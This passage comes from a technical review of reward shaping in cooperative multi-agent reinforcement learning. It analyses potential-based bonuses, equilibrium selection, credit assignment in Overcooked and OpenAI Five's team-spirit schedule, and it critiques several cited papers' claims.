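| Testing only | 0.02 | About the same as unsteered agents with a shared network | No significant advantage over unsteered agents with separate networks |

The three tests used different noise levels, so they don't isolate the effect of when the noise was added. Still, steering held up best under the heaviest noise and lost most of its advantage under the lightest, so a mismatch between training and use seems to matter more than the amount of noise. This is a concern for designers who train a team in a simulator, where observations are usually cleaner than in the real world.

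### Returns are not causal effects

In all of these experiments, Liu and colleagues compared average returns rather than estimating the causal effect that the method is meant to maximise, which is a change in the probability of reaching a target. Average returns rise if more runs reach the target, but also if every run gets slightly closer to it.

High average secondary returns are still indirect evidence. If the targeted agent rarely incurs a penalty in any of the five runs, most runs probably produced the intended behaviour. But under 5 Save, the agent loses nothing if it discards or plays a card while its teammate holds a 5 without a hint. An agent could avoid most penalties by seldom giving hints, which would defeat the convention's purpose. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because task scores were higher and a team that hardly ever hinted would play badly. Counting how many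 5s received a hint in time would settle whether the agent follows the convention.

Liu and colleagues call the high secondary return in Hanabi strong evidence that the agents reached the preferred Nash equilibrium. The secondary reward depends on the targeted agent's own moves, so a high return doesn't by itself show that the teammate has learned to interpret them. It also doesn't show whether either player could gain by changing strategy while the other's stayed fixed. One could test this by freezing one player, retraining the other on the task reward alone and seeing whether the score rises. If the targeted agent abandoned the convention when retrained this way and the team scored higher, the convention was not an equilibrium of the original game.

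To estimate the causal effect, a researcher would define success, for example as following the convention on at least 90% of the occasions when it applies, and then count the successful runs. Five runs per method are too few for this unless the effect is very large. Suppose all five steered runs succeeded and two of five unsteered runs did. The estimated effect would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. But if steering made no difference and seven of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, the chance that all five steered runs succeeded would still be 10/120, or about 8%.

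No replication, follow-up study or public review of the experiments appears to have come out by early December 2026. A larger test, with 50 steered and 50 unsteered Hanabi runs, would take only about four days if done one after another, since a typical run took about an hour on a single high-end graphics card or similar hardware. It would estimate the causal effect to within about ±0.2, even in the worst case.

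## When does a bonus for one agent leave the team's objective intact?

A bonus changes what the targeted agent maximises, but the designer still judges the team by the task. Liu and colleagues assume in their theory that the extra outcome does not conflict with the task. This is hard to check, so it helps to know which bonuses are safe by construction. "Safe" can mean that the team's best joint policies stay the best, that all the equilibria stay the same, or only that one good equilibrium survives.

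### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Suppose robot A in the two-door game starts between the doors, two steps from each, and the designer wants to encourage it to go right. A bonus of 2 for every step to the right would be risky, because A could step right and back repeatedly, collecting the bonus on each step right without ever reaching a door.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

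F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later count for γ times as much.

If the potential is 0 at the start and 2 one step to the right, with γ = 0.9, stepping right earns A a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Stepping back earns 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to −1.8 because it comes one step later, so the bonuses cancel over the loop. If the formula left out γ, A would gain 2 and then lose 1.8, a net gain of 0.2 per loop.

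The same cancellation works over a whole episode. In an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If all final states have a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. (Difference rewards have no such cancellation, which is why they can mislead an agent over a long task.)

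Whether a potential-based reward preserves the team's objective depends on the potential in the final state. If γ is 1 and the right door keeps a potential of 4 when the episode ends, A gains 4 by finishing there, which is the same as an ordinary bonus of 4 for going right. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this condition on final states comes from later work, not the original theorem. In the one-shot version of the two-door game, where the episode ends as soon as the robots choose, a properly built potential-based reward can't favour either door.

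Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other added reward, apart from one that only rescales the task reward, may make a suboptimal policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

### The same equilibria, but a different one reached

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several learners. If the teammates' policies are fixed, shaping changes agent i's return by −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Its best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. This holds for any number of shaped agents, and each can have its own potentials.

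Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse for games: if the added rewards don't have the potential form, they may change the equilibria of some game. Such rewards can still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged, as some bonuses in the two-door game do.

Preserving the equilibria does not determine which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game with two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe route with a reward of 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. A mismatch is never an equilibrium, since the first agent could take the safe route instead. Devlin and Kudenko trained 100 pairs of agents under each of four reward schemes.

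| Extra reward | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|
| None | On a match 72% of the time |
| Potentials that favour a match | On a match 100% of the time |
| Potentials that favour a mismatch | On the safe route, and never on a match |
| Ordinary rewards that favour a mismatch | On a mismatch |

The ordinary rewards gave 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch was therefore worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while a match was worth 20 and the safe route 9. The misleading potentials couldn't make a mismatch worthwhile in this way, but they did lead the agents away from the best outcome. Measured as causal effects, the good potentials raised the probability of the best outcome by 0.28 and the misleading ones lowered it by 0.72, without changing any equilibrium.

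*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values in each state s are higher by the potential Φ(s). Poor initial values only slow learning for an agent on its own, but in a team, initial values affect what the agents try early on, and this can determine which joint policy they settle on.

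How a potential-based bonus affects learning depends on the algorithm. For a plain policy gradient method, the constant −Φ(s₀) acts like a baseline, so the bonus doesn't change the average update. It can still affect a Q-learner, which chooses actions using its early value estimates.

Devlin and Kudenko gave shaping to both agents. They also cite an earlier experiment by Babes and colleagues in which an agent with shaping led one without it to a joint policy with a higher average reward. This is closer to what Liu and colleagues want.

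The potentials may even change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the equilibria still stay the same if each potential is the one in force when the agent entered that state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

In a version of the same game where the safe route gave a reward of 5, agents received potentials drawn at random on every visit. No pair settled on a mismatch, even when the random potentials favoured one. Pairs without shaping found the best outcome less than 10% of the time. Pairs with random potentials found it more often, because the noise changed how they explored. These results matter for designers who generate potentials automatically, as *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with vision models.

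### Bonuses that only break ties

A designer who wants the right-hand door for its own sake needs a bonus that doesn't cancel out. If that bonus is small enough, it is still harmless to the team's best policies.

Let J(π) be the team objective and S(π) the expected total bonus under joint policy π. Suppose the best value of J exceeds the second-best by d, and S always lies between m and M. If M − m is less than d, every joint policy that maximises J + S also maximises J. To prove this, let π* maximise J and let π be a joint policy that doesn't. Then

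J(π) + S(π) ≤ J(π*) − d + M < J(π*) + m ≤ J(π*) + S(π*),

so π can't maximise the sum. In the two-door game d is 10 and the bonus ranges from 0 to w, so the condition is that w is below 10.

The gap d exists only among deterministic policies, because randomising can produce any average between 0 and 10. The conclusion still holds for randomised policies in such a game. A mixture's value is an average of the values of the policies it mixes, so it reaches the maximum only if all of them do.

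A card game is less convenient. Two Hanabi strategies might differ in only one deal in a million, which makes d tiny and the condition useless. But a weaker bound needs no gap. If π maximises J + S, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ S(π) − S(π*) ≤ M − m.

The bonus can reduce the team's task score by at most the range of the bonus. If a Hanabi player breaks the 5 Save convention at most 30 times a game, the team loses at most the 0.6 points worked out earlier, out of a possible 25.

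Neither bound covers teams that settle on a joint policy with less than the maximum reward. In the climbing game, the best reward is 11 and the second-best is 7, so a bonus of 2 for A playing a2 is well within the limit and keeps the best joint policy optimal. But when B plays b1, A gets 6 + 2 = 8 for a2 and only 7 for a1. Learners that would have stayed at 7 move to a team reward of 6, and B has no reason to switch actions.

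*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) has a single agent maximise task reward plus a bonus, subject to the constraint that its task return equals the best possible task return. A bonus of any size can then only break ties between policies that are already optimal for the task. The best possible return isn't known in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate it while learning.

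### One joint policy that is best on both counts

Paying the secondary utility only to the targeted agent, as Liu and colleagues do, needn't destroy the preferred equilibrium. Suppose a joint policy π* maximises both the task utility J and the total utility J + S. If the targeted agent h switches alone to another policy π′ₕ, then

J(π′ₕ, π*₋ₕ) + S(π′ₕ, π*₋ₕ) ≤ J(π*) + S(π*),

so h gains nothing. If a teammate i switches alone, J(π′ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ J(π*), so i gains nothing either. Therefore π* is a Nash equilibrium, even though only one agent receives S.

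This condition places no limit on the size of the bonus. In the two-door game, both-right maximises both quantities for any positive w. The condition can hold whether S depends on the targeted agent's own actions or on its teammates'. A bonus that meets the tie-breaker condition always meets this one too, because under the tie-breaker condition any policy that maximises the total also maximises the task objective.

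Liu and colleagues' claim that the team will reach the preferred equilibrium rests on essentially this argument, which proves only that the equilibrium exists.

### When total utility works like a shared reward

More follows if the bonus depends only on what the targeted agent itself does and each agent acts once. When A switches doors, A's own reward is the total utility, so the two change by the same amount. When B switches, the bonus stays where it was, so B's reward and the total utility again change by the same amount. Game theorists call a function with this property an exact potential. (It is unrelated to Φ, which belongs to states.)

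If the robots take turns switching actions whenever it benefits them, each switch raises the total utility. Because there are finitely many joint actions, they must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. Gradient learners benefit too, because the two robots' separate gradients together form the gradient of the total utility, just as they form the gradient of the team objective when there is no bonus. The team then increases the total utility, which may or may not increase the task score.

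A bonus that depends on B's action can break this property. Suppose A receives 15 whenever the robots choose different doors. A then prefers a mismatch, worth 15, to a match, worth 10, while B still wants to match. Whichever doors they choose, one robot wants to switch, so they never settle. In longer tasks, the property can easily fail because teammates can usually affect the states in which the targeted agent earns its bonus.

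### Why one size of bonus can't do both jobs

These conditions conflict in the two-door game. The bonus must be above 10 to eliminate the both-left outcome, but only a bonus below 10 is sure not to override the task. The conflict matters if the designer is wrong about the right-hand door. Suppose that door turns out to be useless, and the team earns 10 only when both robots go left.

| Bonus for A going right | If both doors work | If only the left door works |
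|---|---|---|
| 9 | Both-left and both-right are equilibria | Both-left is still an equilibrium, and the team earns 10 |
| 11 | Only both-right is an equilibrium | A always goes right, and the team earns 0 |

The bonus that reliably steers the team when the designer is right also reliably ruins it when the designer is wrong.

The same conflict arises whenever an unwanted equilibrium is as good for the task as the preferred one and the targeted agent would lower the task score by leaving it unilaterally. The score after the agent leaves is at best the second-best, so leaving lowers the score by at least d. A bonus must exceed this loss to make the agent leave, but the tie-breaker condition requires the bonus's range to be below d, so no bonus can meet both requirements. Liu and colleagues' formal set-up is an example of this case.

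A small bonus can move agents out of an unwanted equilibrium and leave the team's objective intact when that equilibrium is bad for the task. Suppose the two warehouse companies shared one reward: 9 if both organise for space, 5 if both organise for speed and 3 if they differ. The reward is 4 higher when both choose space than when both choose speed, but if one company switches from speed to space alone, the shared reward falls by only 2. A bonus of 3 to one company for choosing space meets both conditions because it is more than 2 and less than 4.

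When the equilibria are equally good, the designer can instead give a large bonus temporarily and then withdraw it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes et al., 2024) mentions reducing a shaping reward to zero as an established way to preserve the best policies. In the two-door game, a temporary bonus of 11 moves both robots to the right, and they stay there afterwards because both going right was already an equilibrium. If the right door is useless, A has an incentive to return to the left once the bonus is gone, as long as B still goes left some of the time. Training must then continue without the bonus for long enough to undo any damage, and an agent that has stopped exploring may not learn that its reward has changed.

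### Bonuses that learn to serve the team

A designer can also let an algorithm choose the bonus. In *LIIR*, Du, Han and colleagues (2019) gave each agent its own learned reward on top of the team reward, and tested the method on StarCraft II battles. At the lower level of training, each agent improves its policy using the combined reward. At the upper level, the algorithm adjusts the learned rewards so that these policy updates increase the team reward, which is the only objective at that level.

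The two-door game shows what this does. As before, p and q are the probabilities that A and B go right, but the algorithm now learns A's bonus w. After one update with step size α, A's new probability is

p′ = p + α(20q − 10 + w).

Raising w by a small amount raises p′ by α times that amount. The team objective has slope 20q − 10 in p, so the effect of w on the objective is roughly α(20q − 10). The algorithm therefore raises the bonus if B goes right more than half the time and lowers it otherwise. If only the left door works, the algorithm lowers the bonus unless B never goes left.

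A learned bonus of this kind is much less likely to override the task than one fixed by hand. But it pulls A towards whichever door B already favours, so it can't express the designer's preference for the right-hand door. It also offers a weaker safeguard than a proof about equilibria, because the upper level optimises the correct objective by gradient and, like any gradient method, can stop at a poor joint policy.

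Later methods keep this structure and change what goes into the learned reward. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) incorporates human expertise into it. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) ranks the agents against one another to make their behavior more diverse. It acknowledges that the action with the highest learned reward for one agent may oppose the team's reward.

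### Making curiosity rewards cancel

Many bonuses depend on more than the current state. For example, an intrinsic reward, which the learning system generates itself, might encourage the agent to visit places it has rarely seen, and it changes as the agent gains experience. Forbes and colleagues' method, PBIM, converts such rewards into a potential-based form. In its simplest version, the agent receives every intrinsic reward as usual, and the last step of the episode subtracts their discounted sum. The agent still gets early encouragement to explore, but no policy has a net gain from the intrinsic rewards by the end of the episode.

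*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that this conversion preserves the set of optimal policies in episodic tasks. The intrinsic reward can depend on almost anything, provided it meets a condition at the end of the episode. The paper also introduces a wider family of conversions, GRM, and proves that this family includes every potential-based reward that preserves optimality. The theorems cover a single learner, but holding the teammates fixed, as Devlin and Kudenko do, should extend them to equilibria in a team, since an agent whose bonuses always sum to zero has the same best responses as before.

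Liu and colleagues could treat their Hanabi penalty this way. The only lasting reason for the targeted player to follow the convention would then be that its partner had learned to expect it, which is enough when the designer is choosing among equally good equilibria.

Some guarantees don't need the potential form, but they hold in fewer settings. *ARMS* (2026), which automatically generates shaping rewards for teams with rare rewards, proves that the equilibria stay the same if each agent's new reward ranks all possible episodes in the same order as the old one. The proof assumes a deterministic environment because, when outcomes are random, a new reward can keep this order and still change which choice is best. If three outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10, a certain 6 beats a coin toss between 0 and 10, which averages 5. Raising the 10 to 20 keeps the order but raises the coin toss's average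 to 10, so it now beats the certain 6. A teammate that acts at random can cause the same problem.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, mix each robot's own reward with the best reward its neighbours could get after its move. They prove that this leads to the best joint outcome when the two parts have equal weight, all the other robots act as one fully cooperative agent, and no robot has arrived yet. In their experiments, the robots completed more tasks, by over 20 percentage points in the most crowded maps. But the neighbours' part had a tuned weight of about 0.17 instead of 0.5, so the theorem doesn't explain this improvement.

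Urgun and Gungor (2026) observe in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* that most practical reward shaping consists of bonuses for particular events, such as picking up an object, and that these bonuses are not guaranteed to preserve the task's best policies or its equilibria.

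## When does a bonus for one agent work against the team?

Bonuses without a guarantee often help, and some tasks are almost impossible to learn without them. When a bonus harms the team, the designer has usually rewarded an event that doesn't help the task, rewarded the wrong agent for an event that does, or made the bonus so large that it outweighs the task reward. These mistakes can combine, as when a large bonus draws robot A to a right-hand door that doesn't help the task.

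### Who gets paid for an onion

The clearest evidence on giving a bonus to the wrong agent comes from Urgun and Gungor, who used the cooking game Overcooked, a common test of cooperation. In a layout called Forced Coordination, a counter separates two chefs. The supplier can reach the ingredients and dishes and has to pass them across to the cook, who can reach the pot. Delivering a soup with three onions earns a reward of 20, which the chefs split equally. Any other soup earns nothing.

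Agents trained on this reward alone never delivered a valid soup in five runs. The game therefore has built-in bonuses of 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Each bonus goes to the chef who performs the action. The supplier gets no bonus for handing over an onion, because the cook puts it in the pot.

Urgun and Gungor trained the chefs with a version of MAPPO that keeps their rewards separate. Its critic estimates each agent's future return, and each agent's update uses the estimate for that agent. Moving a bonus from one chef to the other therefore changes what they learn, even if the total reward stays the same.

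The next experiment compared two ways of dividing the same bonuses. The average task return was 65.6, or just over three valid soups per episode, when the chefs split every bonus equally. It fell to 0.4, or one valid soup in 50 episodes, when each bonus went only to the chef who acted. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 40.9 to 91.6.

A second test, using a reward that a large language model had designed, had a similar result. When the cook put an onion in the pot, this reward gave 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier, and the supplier's quarter share was enough to keep it working. Giving the cook all 6 reduced the return by 67.7, again to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

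In both tests, the supplier still received half of the 20 for each valid soup. That would have encouraged it to keep passing onions if the team had already been delivering valid soups, but early in training the team almost never did. Liu and colleagues' argument relies on a shared task reward to make teammates adapt to the targeted agent, but teammates can learn to adapt only if they receive that reward often enough.

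The tests involved only two agents and five runs for each reward. Urgun and Gungor also didn't train the acting-chef versions for longer, so cooperation may have been very slow to emerge rather than impossible. The effect applies only to learners that keep rewards separate. Algorithms that train on a single team reward, such as VDN and QMIX, add the chefs' bonuses together, so it doesn't matter which chef received them.

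### Worthless soups and the wrong food

The built-in bonuses also reward invalid soups, because chefs can start cooking before all three onions are in the pot and the bonus of 5 applies to any cooked soup. Teams trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

The cook's rewards help explain this. A one-onion soup earns the cook 8: 3 for the onion and 5 for the pick-up. A valid three-onion soup earns 24: 9 for the onions, 5 for the pick-up and 10 for the delivery. Both soups earn 8 per onion, but the cook gets the reward sooner with the one-onion soup and needs less from the supplier.

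Urgun and Gungor's results make it possible to compare the two mistakes.

| Reward | Cook's reward for collecting a worthless soup | Who gets credit for adding an onion | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 5 | Cook only | 0.4 |
| Built-in bonuses plus a penalty for worthless soups | −0.5 | Cook only | 0.0 (one run) |
| Built-in bonuses, split equally | 2.5 | Both chefs | 65.6 |
| Language model's final design | −0.01 | Both chefs | 87.2 |

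In this kitchen, who received the bonuses clearly mattered more than discouraging worthless soups. Discouraging them did not help while the supplier received no bonus. Splitting the bonuses made cooperation possible, even though the team still delivered 1.2 worthless soups per episode. The final design reduced that to 0.17, but whether it improved task return over the split bonuses is uncertain (95% CI for the difference −8.8 to 50.3).

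Urgun and Gungor found a milder problem in the foraging benchmark. Two agents had 50 steps to collect three pieces of food, and each piece required both of them. A hand-written bonus rewarded each agent for approaching the food nearest to it. If the agents are nearest to different pieces, this bonus leads them to different places, where neither can collect anything.

The problem was measured against a common target, the food that both agents could reach soonest. The bonus averaged 0.056 on steps where an agent approached its own nearest food while the team got farther from the common target, but only 0.031 for progress towards the common target. The language model's final design changed these amounts to −0.010 and 0.086.

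On a scale from 0 to 1, the team's final return was 0.66 with the hand-written bonus, 0.70 with no bonus and 0.88 with the final design. The difference between the first two is well within the variation between runs, and the hand-written bonus made learning faster, so its main drawback was missing the gain that the final design achieved. The bonus is a discounted difference in distance, which is the potential-based form. A bonus of this form leaves every equilibrium in place, but it can still send agents to the wrong food while they learn.

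### Bonuses that move the equilibrium

Bonuses can also change where agents settle, however long they train. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that we can solve exactly. Two agents each choose a number, a₁ and a₂, and the team reward is

R = −¼[(a₁ − a₂ − 1)² + 2(a₁ + a₂)²].

The team's reward is highest when the two agents' numbers differ by 1 and add up to 0. Each agent learns only the average of its choices, and random noise with a variance of 1 is added to every choice. The best averages are therefore ½ for agent 1 and −½ for agent 2. The noise lowers the team's reward by 1.5 on average, so the best expected reward is −1.5.

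Each agent also receives one bonus that is highest at +1 and another that is highest at −1:

−½(a − 1)² and −½(a + 1)².

The designer weights the first bonus by α and the second by 1 − α. Their weighted sum is highest at 2α − 1, so α = ¾ pulls the agent towards ½.

| Where the bonuses pull agents 1 and 2 | Where they settle on average | Expected team reward |
|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | ½ and −½ | −1.5 |
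| ½ and −½ (matched) | ½ and −½ | −1.5 |
| 0 and 0 (same weights) | ¼ and −¼ | −1.5625 |
| −½ and ½ (swapped) | 0 and 0 | −1.75 |

With bonuses, the agents settle halfway between the team's best positions and the positions the bonuses favour. The matched and swapped versions use the same two sets of weights, but the swapped version gives each agent the set meant for the other. The swap lowers the team's reward by 0.25, and further training can't recover the loss because (0, 0) is now the only equilibrium.

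Wang, Guo and colleagues use the example to show, correctly, that agents can do better with different weights than with any weights they share. The matched bonuses don't lead to better final positions than no bonuses, but they get the agents there faster. If both agents start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, their distance from the best positions shrinks by 20% per update with matched bonuses and by 10% without them.

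The size of a bonus determines how much a mistake costs. If the designer multiplies the swapped bonuses by λ, the team loses

(λ/(1 + λ))².

The loss is 0.25 when λ is 1, but only about 0.03 when λ is 0.2. As λ grows, the loss approaches 1 because the agents increasingly ignore the team reward. Wang, Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained two agents to cover two landmarks. Learning was stable when individual rewards had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, but unstable at 0.5.

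They also calculate what one small policy update does to the team. Let g be the gradient of the team objective for one agent's parameters, and b the gradient of that agent's bonus. The agent moves in the direction g + b, so its effect on the team objective is proportional to

g · (g + b) = |g|² + g · b.

The update harms the team only if the bonus opposes the team gradient strongly enough that g · b < −|g|². But when the team reward is very rare, the agent's estimate of g is close to zero, so the agent learns from the bonus alone. This happened to the cook, while the supplier had little to learn from.

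### A claimed limit on learned bonuses

LIIR adjusts each agent's learned bonus to raise the team reward. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) tested a system in which each agent learns its own shaping reward from local observations. Akella trained each method three times on the three-agent landmark task.

| Method | Average score | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
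|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| Independent learning | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent learning with learned bonuses | −24.20 | 0.89 |

Akella's scores don't show that good coordination requires centralised training, as Akella concludes. The task's own reward subtracts the distances to the landmarks and a penalty for collisions, so it can never be above zero. MAPPO's positive score must therefore include the hand-written bonuses Akella added for approaching and covering landmarks, so it is unclear which team did best at the task. MAPPO also covered the fewest landmarks.

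The statistics are also inconsistent. Akella reports a standardised difference of 2.84 between MAPPO and the agents with learned bonuses, but the published means and standard deviations give about 42. At most, the experiment suggests that learned bonuses didn't help independent learners in this one task.

The paper also states a "Fundamental Limitation Theorem", that an equilibrium of the agents' individual objectives need not be the team's optimum, even if each agent has the best possible shaping reward. This is true but weak, since the climbing game has a poor equilibrium even without shaping.

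Akella draws a stronger conclusion, that individual optimisation "fundamentally cannot recover global coordination strategies", but offers only a proof sketch. In the sketch, agents maximise the environment's reward plus their shaping reward, but the gradient omits the environment's reward, the part that gives them a reason to coordinate. The game with two numbers is a counterexample, because each agent's bonus depends only on its own choice, yet the matched bonuses lead the pair to the team's optimum.

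### When a little self-interest helps

Rewarding agents partly for their own results can produce a higher total reward than sharing all rewards. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) studies this in a game called Cleanup, which has six agents, an orchard and a river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and cleaning gives no reward.

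Radke and colleagues trained agents on different mixtures of their own reward, the average reward of their two-agent team and the average reward of the whole group of six. Agents trained only on their own rewards did worst. Agents trained only on the group average earned an average of 230.3 each per episode. A mixture of 20% own reward and 80% group average raised this by 33%, to 305.5.

The gain came from a better division of labour. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples, while with the mixture two cleaned and four picked. Under full sharing, each apple adds 1/6 (about 0.17) to every agent's reward, whoever picks it. With the mixture, an apple adds 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 for the agent that picks it and 0.13 for everyone else. This made picking more rewarding, and the two cleaners still received enough to keep cleaning.

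Under full sharing, the agents would also have earned more with four pickers and two cleaners, but they failed to discover this, so the problem wasn't that full sharing gave them the wrong objective. Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward. Their results for smaller groups fit this explanation. Agents that put 80% of the weight on their two-agent team and 20% on themselves earned 299.4, almost as much as with the best mixture.

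The same approach didn't improve on full sharing in the other game tested, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to give up some reward so that the other gains a larger amount. Agents that shared all rewards learned to cooperate with everyone, while agents that put a large weight on their own reward learned not to cooperate. Every agent should do the same thing in this game, so there are no separate roles to discover.

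Cleanup also differs from the usual team task because each agent earns its own reward, and the researchers add these up to judge the group. The 33% figure comes from one of the best of 21 mixtures, each tested in eight runs, so it may be somewhat optimistic. Still, it is good evidence that the reward a designer uses to judge a team isn't always the best one to train on.

### Individual rewards as a guide

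Individual rewards are also useful when agents hardly ever receive the team reward. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests several ways of combining the two, including on tasks where the individual rewards eventually hinder the team.

In one such task, three agents have to reach a small landmark at the same time. Their individual rewards encourage them to approach it and to avoid collisions. At first, these rewards help them learn where to go. But each agent is five times as large as the landmark, so they can't all reach it without colliding. Agents that learned only from individual rewards succeeded less often as training went on.

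Another task has two landmarks, and a landmark counts as discovered only when at least two agents are there at once. Each agent loses reward according to its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark. When the agents discover one landmark, their penalty grows because the other is far away. They can avoid this by stopping just before a discovery, so a reward for approaching landmarks can teach them not to discover landmarks.

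A method called IRAT gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from the frequent individual rewards and chooses the actions during training. The team policy learns from the same experience but uses the team reward. A penalty on the difference between the policies keeps them similar. Early in training, the penalty mainly pulls the team policy towards the individual one, so that the team policy picks up useful skills. Later, it mainly pulls the individual policy towards the team one. After training, the agents use only the team policy.

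Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested IRAT in a football simulator. The team earned 1 for a goal, and individual players received rewards or penalties for their positions, shots, passes and possession of the ball. IRAT reached an average of six goals per test game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million.

Agents trained only on goals caught up with IRAT near the end of 50 million steps. Agents trained on the simple sum of individual and team rewards improved quickly but never reached that level. Those trained only on individual rewards began to score fewer goals after about 15 million steps, as they found better ways to earn those rewards. This is strong evidence that useful bonuses can become harmful later in training, though the football results come from only four runs per method.

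Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* that a weighted sum of individual and team rewards makes learning swing between the two. In their task, four bodyguards protect a person in a crowd, and each guard must also keep a suitable distance from them. They trained one critic for the shared security reward and another for each guard's distance reward. In a simulated shopping mall, this improved the average security return from −7.59 to −6.27 and the distance return from −1.44 to −0.30.

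However, the method adds the gradients from the two critics with equal weight. If both critics are accurate, this amounts to following the gradient of the summed rewards. Separate critics can improve the estimates, but they don't stop a bonus from outweighing the task. This may be why a method with separate critics also finished below goal-only training in the football experiment.

### Moving gradually to the team reward

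The best-known example of changing the mixture during training is OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 in teams of five. Its characters, called heroes, earned individual rewards for events such as kills and for gains in wealth. A setting called team spirit determined how much they shared. OpenAI (2018) describes it as the weight on the average of the team's rewards relative to a hero's own. If ρᵢ is hero i's own reward, ρ̄ is the team average and τ is the team spirit, hero i receives

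rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 in an early version of its Dota 2 system. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a rise from 0.3 to 1 for the final system. In a second, simplified training run, τ started at 0.3 and, from day 13, rose gradually to 0.8. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1 later, but this run matched the original system's skill before then.

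Starting low was meant to reduce noise in the gradient. The last column below compares the typical noise from the four teammates with the strength of the hero's own signal, assuming the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount.

| Team spirit | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's reward | Noise relative to own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
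| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

At a setting of 0.3, a hero's reward clearly reflects the effects of its own actions but gives it little incentive to help teammates. Raising the setting to 1 gives it a full incentive to help, but the noise from teammates is then twice as large as the hero's own signal. Starting low and increasing the setting lets heroes learn basic skills before learning to sacrifice for the team. The second run's final setting of 0.8 happens to be the mixture that worked well in Cleanup.

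OpenAI's success shows that this schedule can work at a very large scale, but not how much the schedule contributed. OpenAI changed many settings during the ten-month run, lacked the resources to test the changes in separate experiments, and doesn't claim that its choices were the best.

Team spirit also changes only how reward is divided among the agents. The five heroes' rewards add up to the same total at every setting, so even at a setting of 1 they still earn reward for kills and wealth as well as for winning. But when OpenAI trained an earlier one-against-one version without such bonuses, rewarding only wins and losses, that version learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version with bonuses.

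## Does rewarding an agent for influencing its teammates help the team?

A bonus for passing onions or approaching food works only if the designer knows which events matter in that task. Researchers have also looked for a bonus that would suit any team, and a popular candidate rewards agents for influencing their teammates. Agents that affect one another may be more likely to coordinate, just as two people carrying a table have to respond to each other constantly.

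### Comparing a teammate's possible responses

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the best-known reward of this kind. Suppose agent k acts first and agent j sees what k did. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the probability of each of j's actions, given what k actually did.
2. Replace k's action with each alternative, keep the rest of the situation fixed, and find j's probabilities again.
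3. Average j's probabilities over all of k's possible actions, weighted by how often k would choose each one. The result describes how j would act if it couldn't see k.
4. Measure how far the probabilities in step 1 are from the average in step 3, and give k that amount as a bonus.

If p(b | aₖ) is the probability that j takes action b after k takes aₖ, and p̄(b) is the average from step 3, k's influence on j is

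Σ_b p(b | aₖ) log [ p(b | aₖ) / p̄(b) ].

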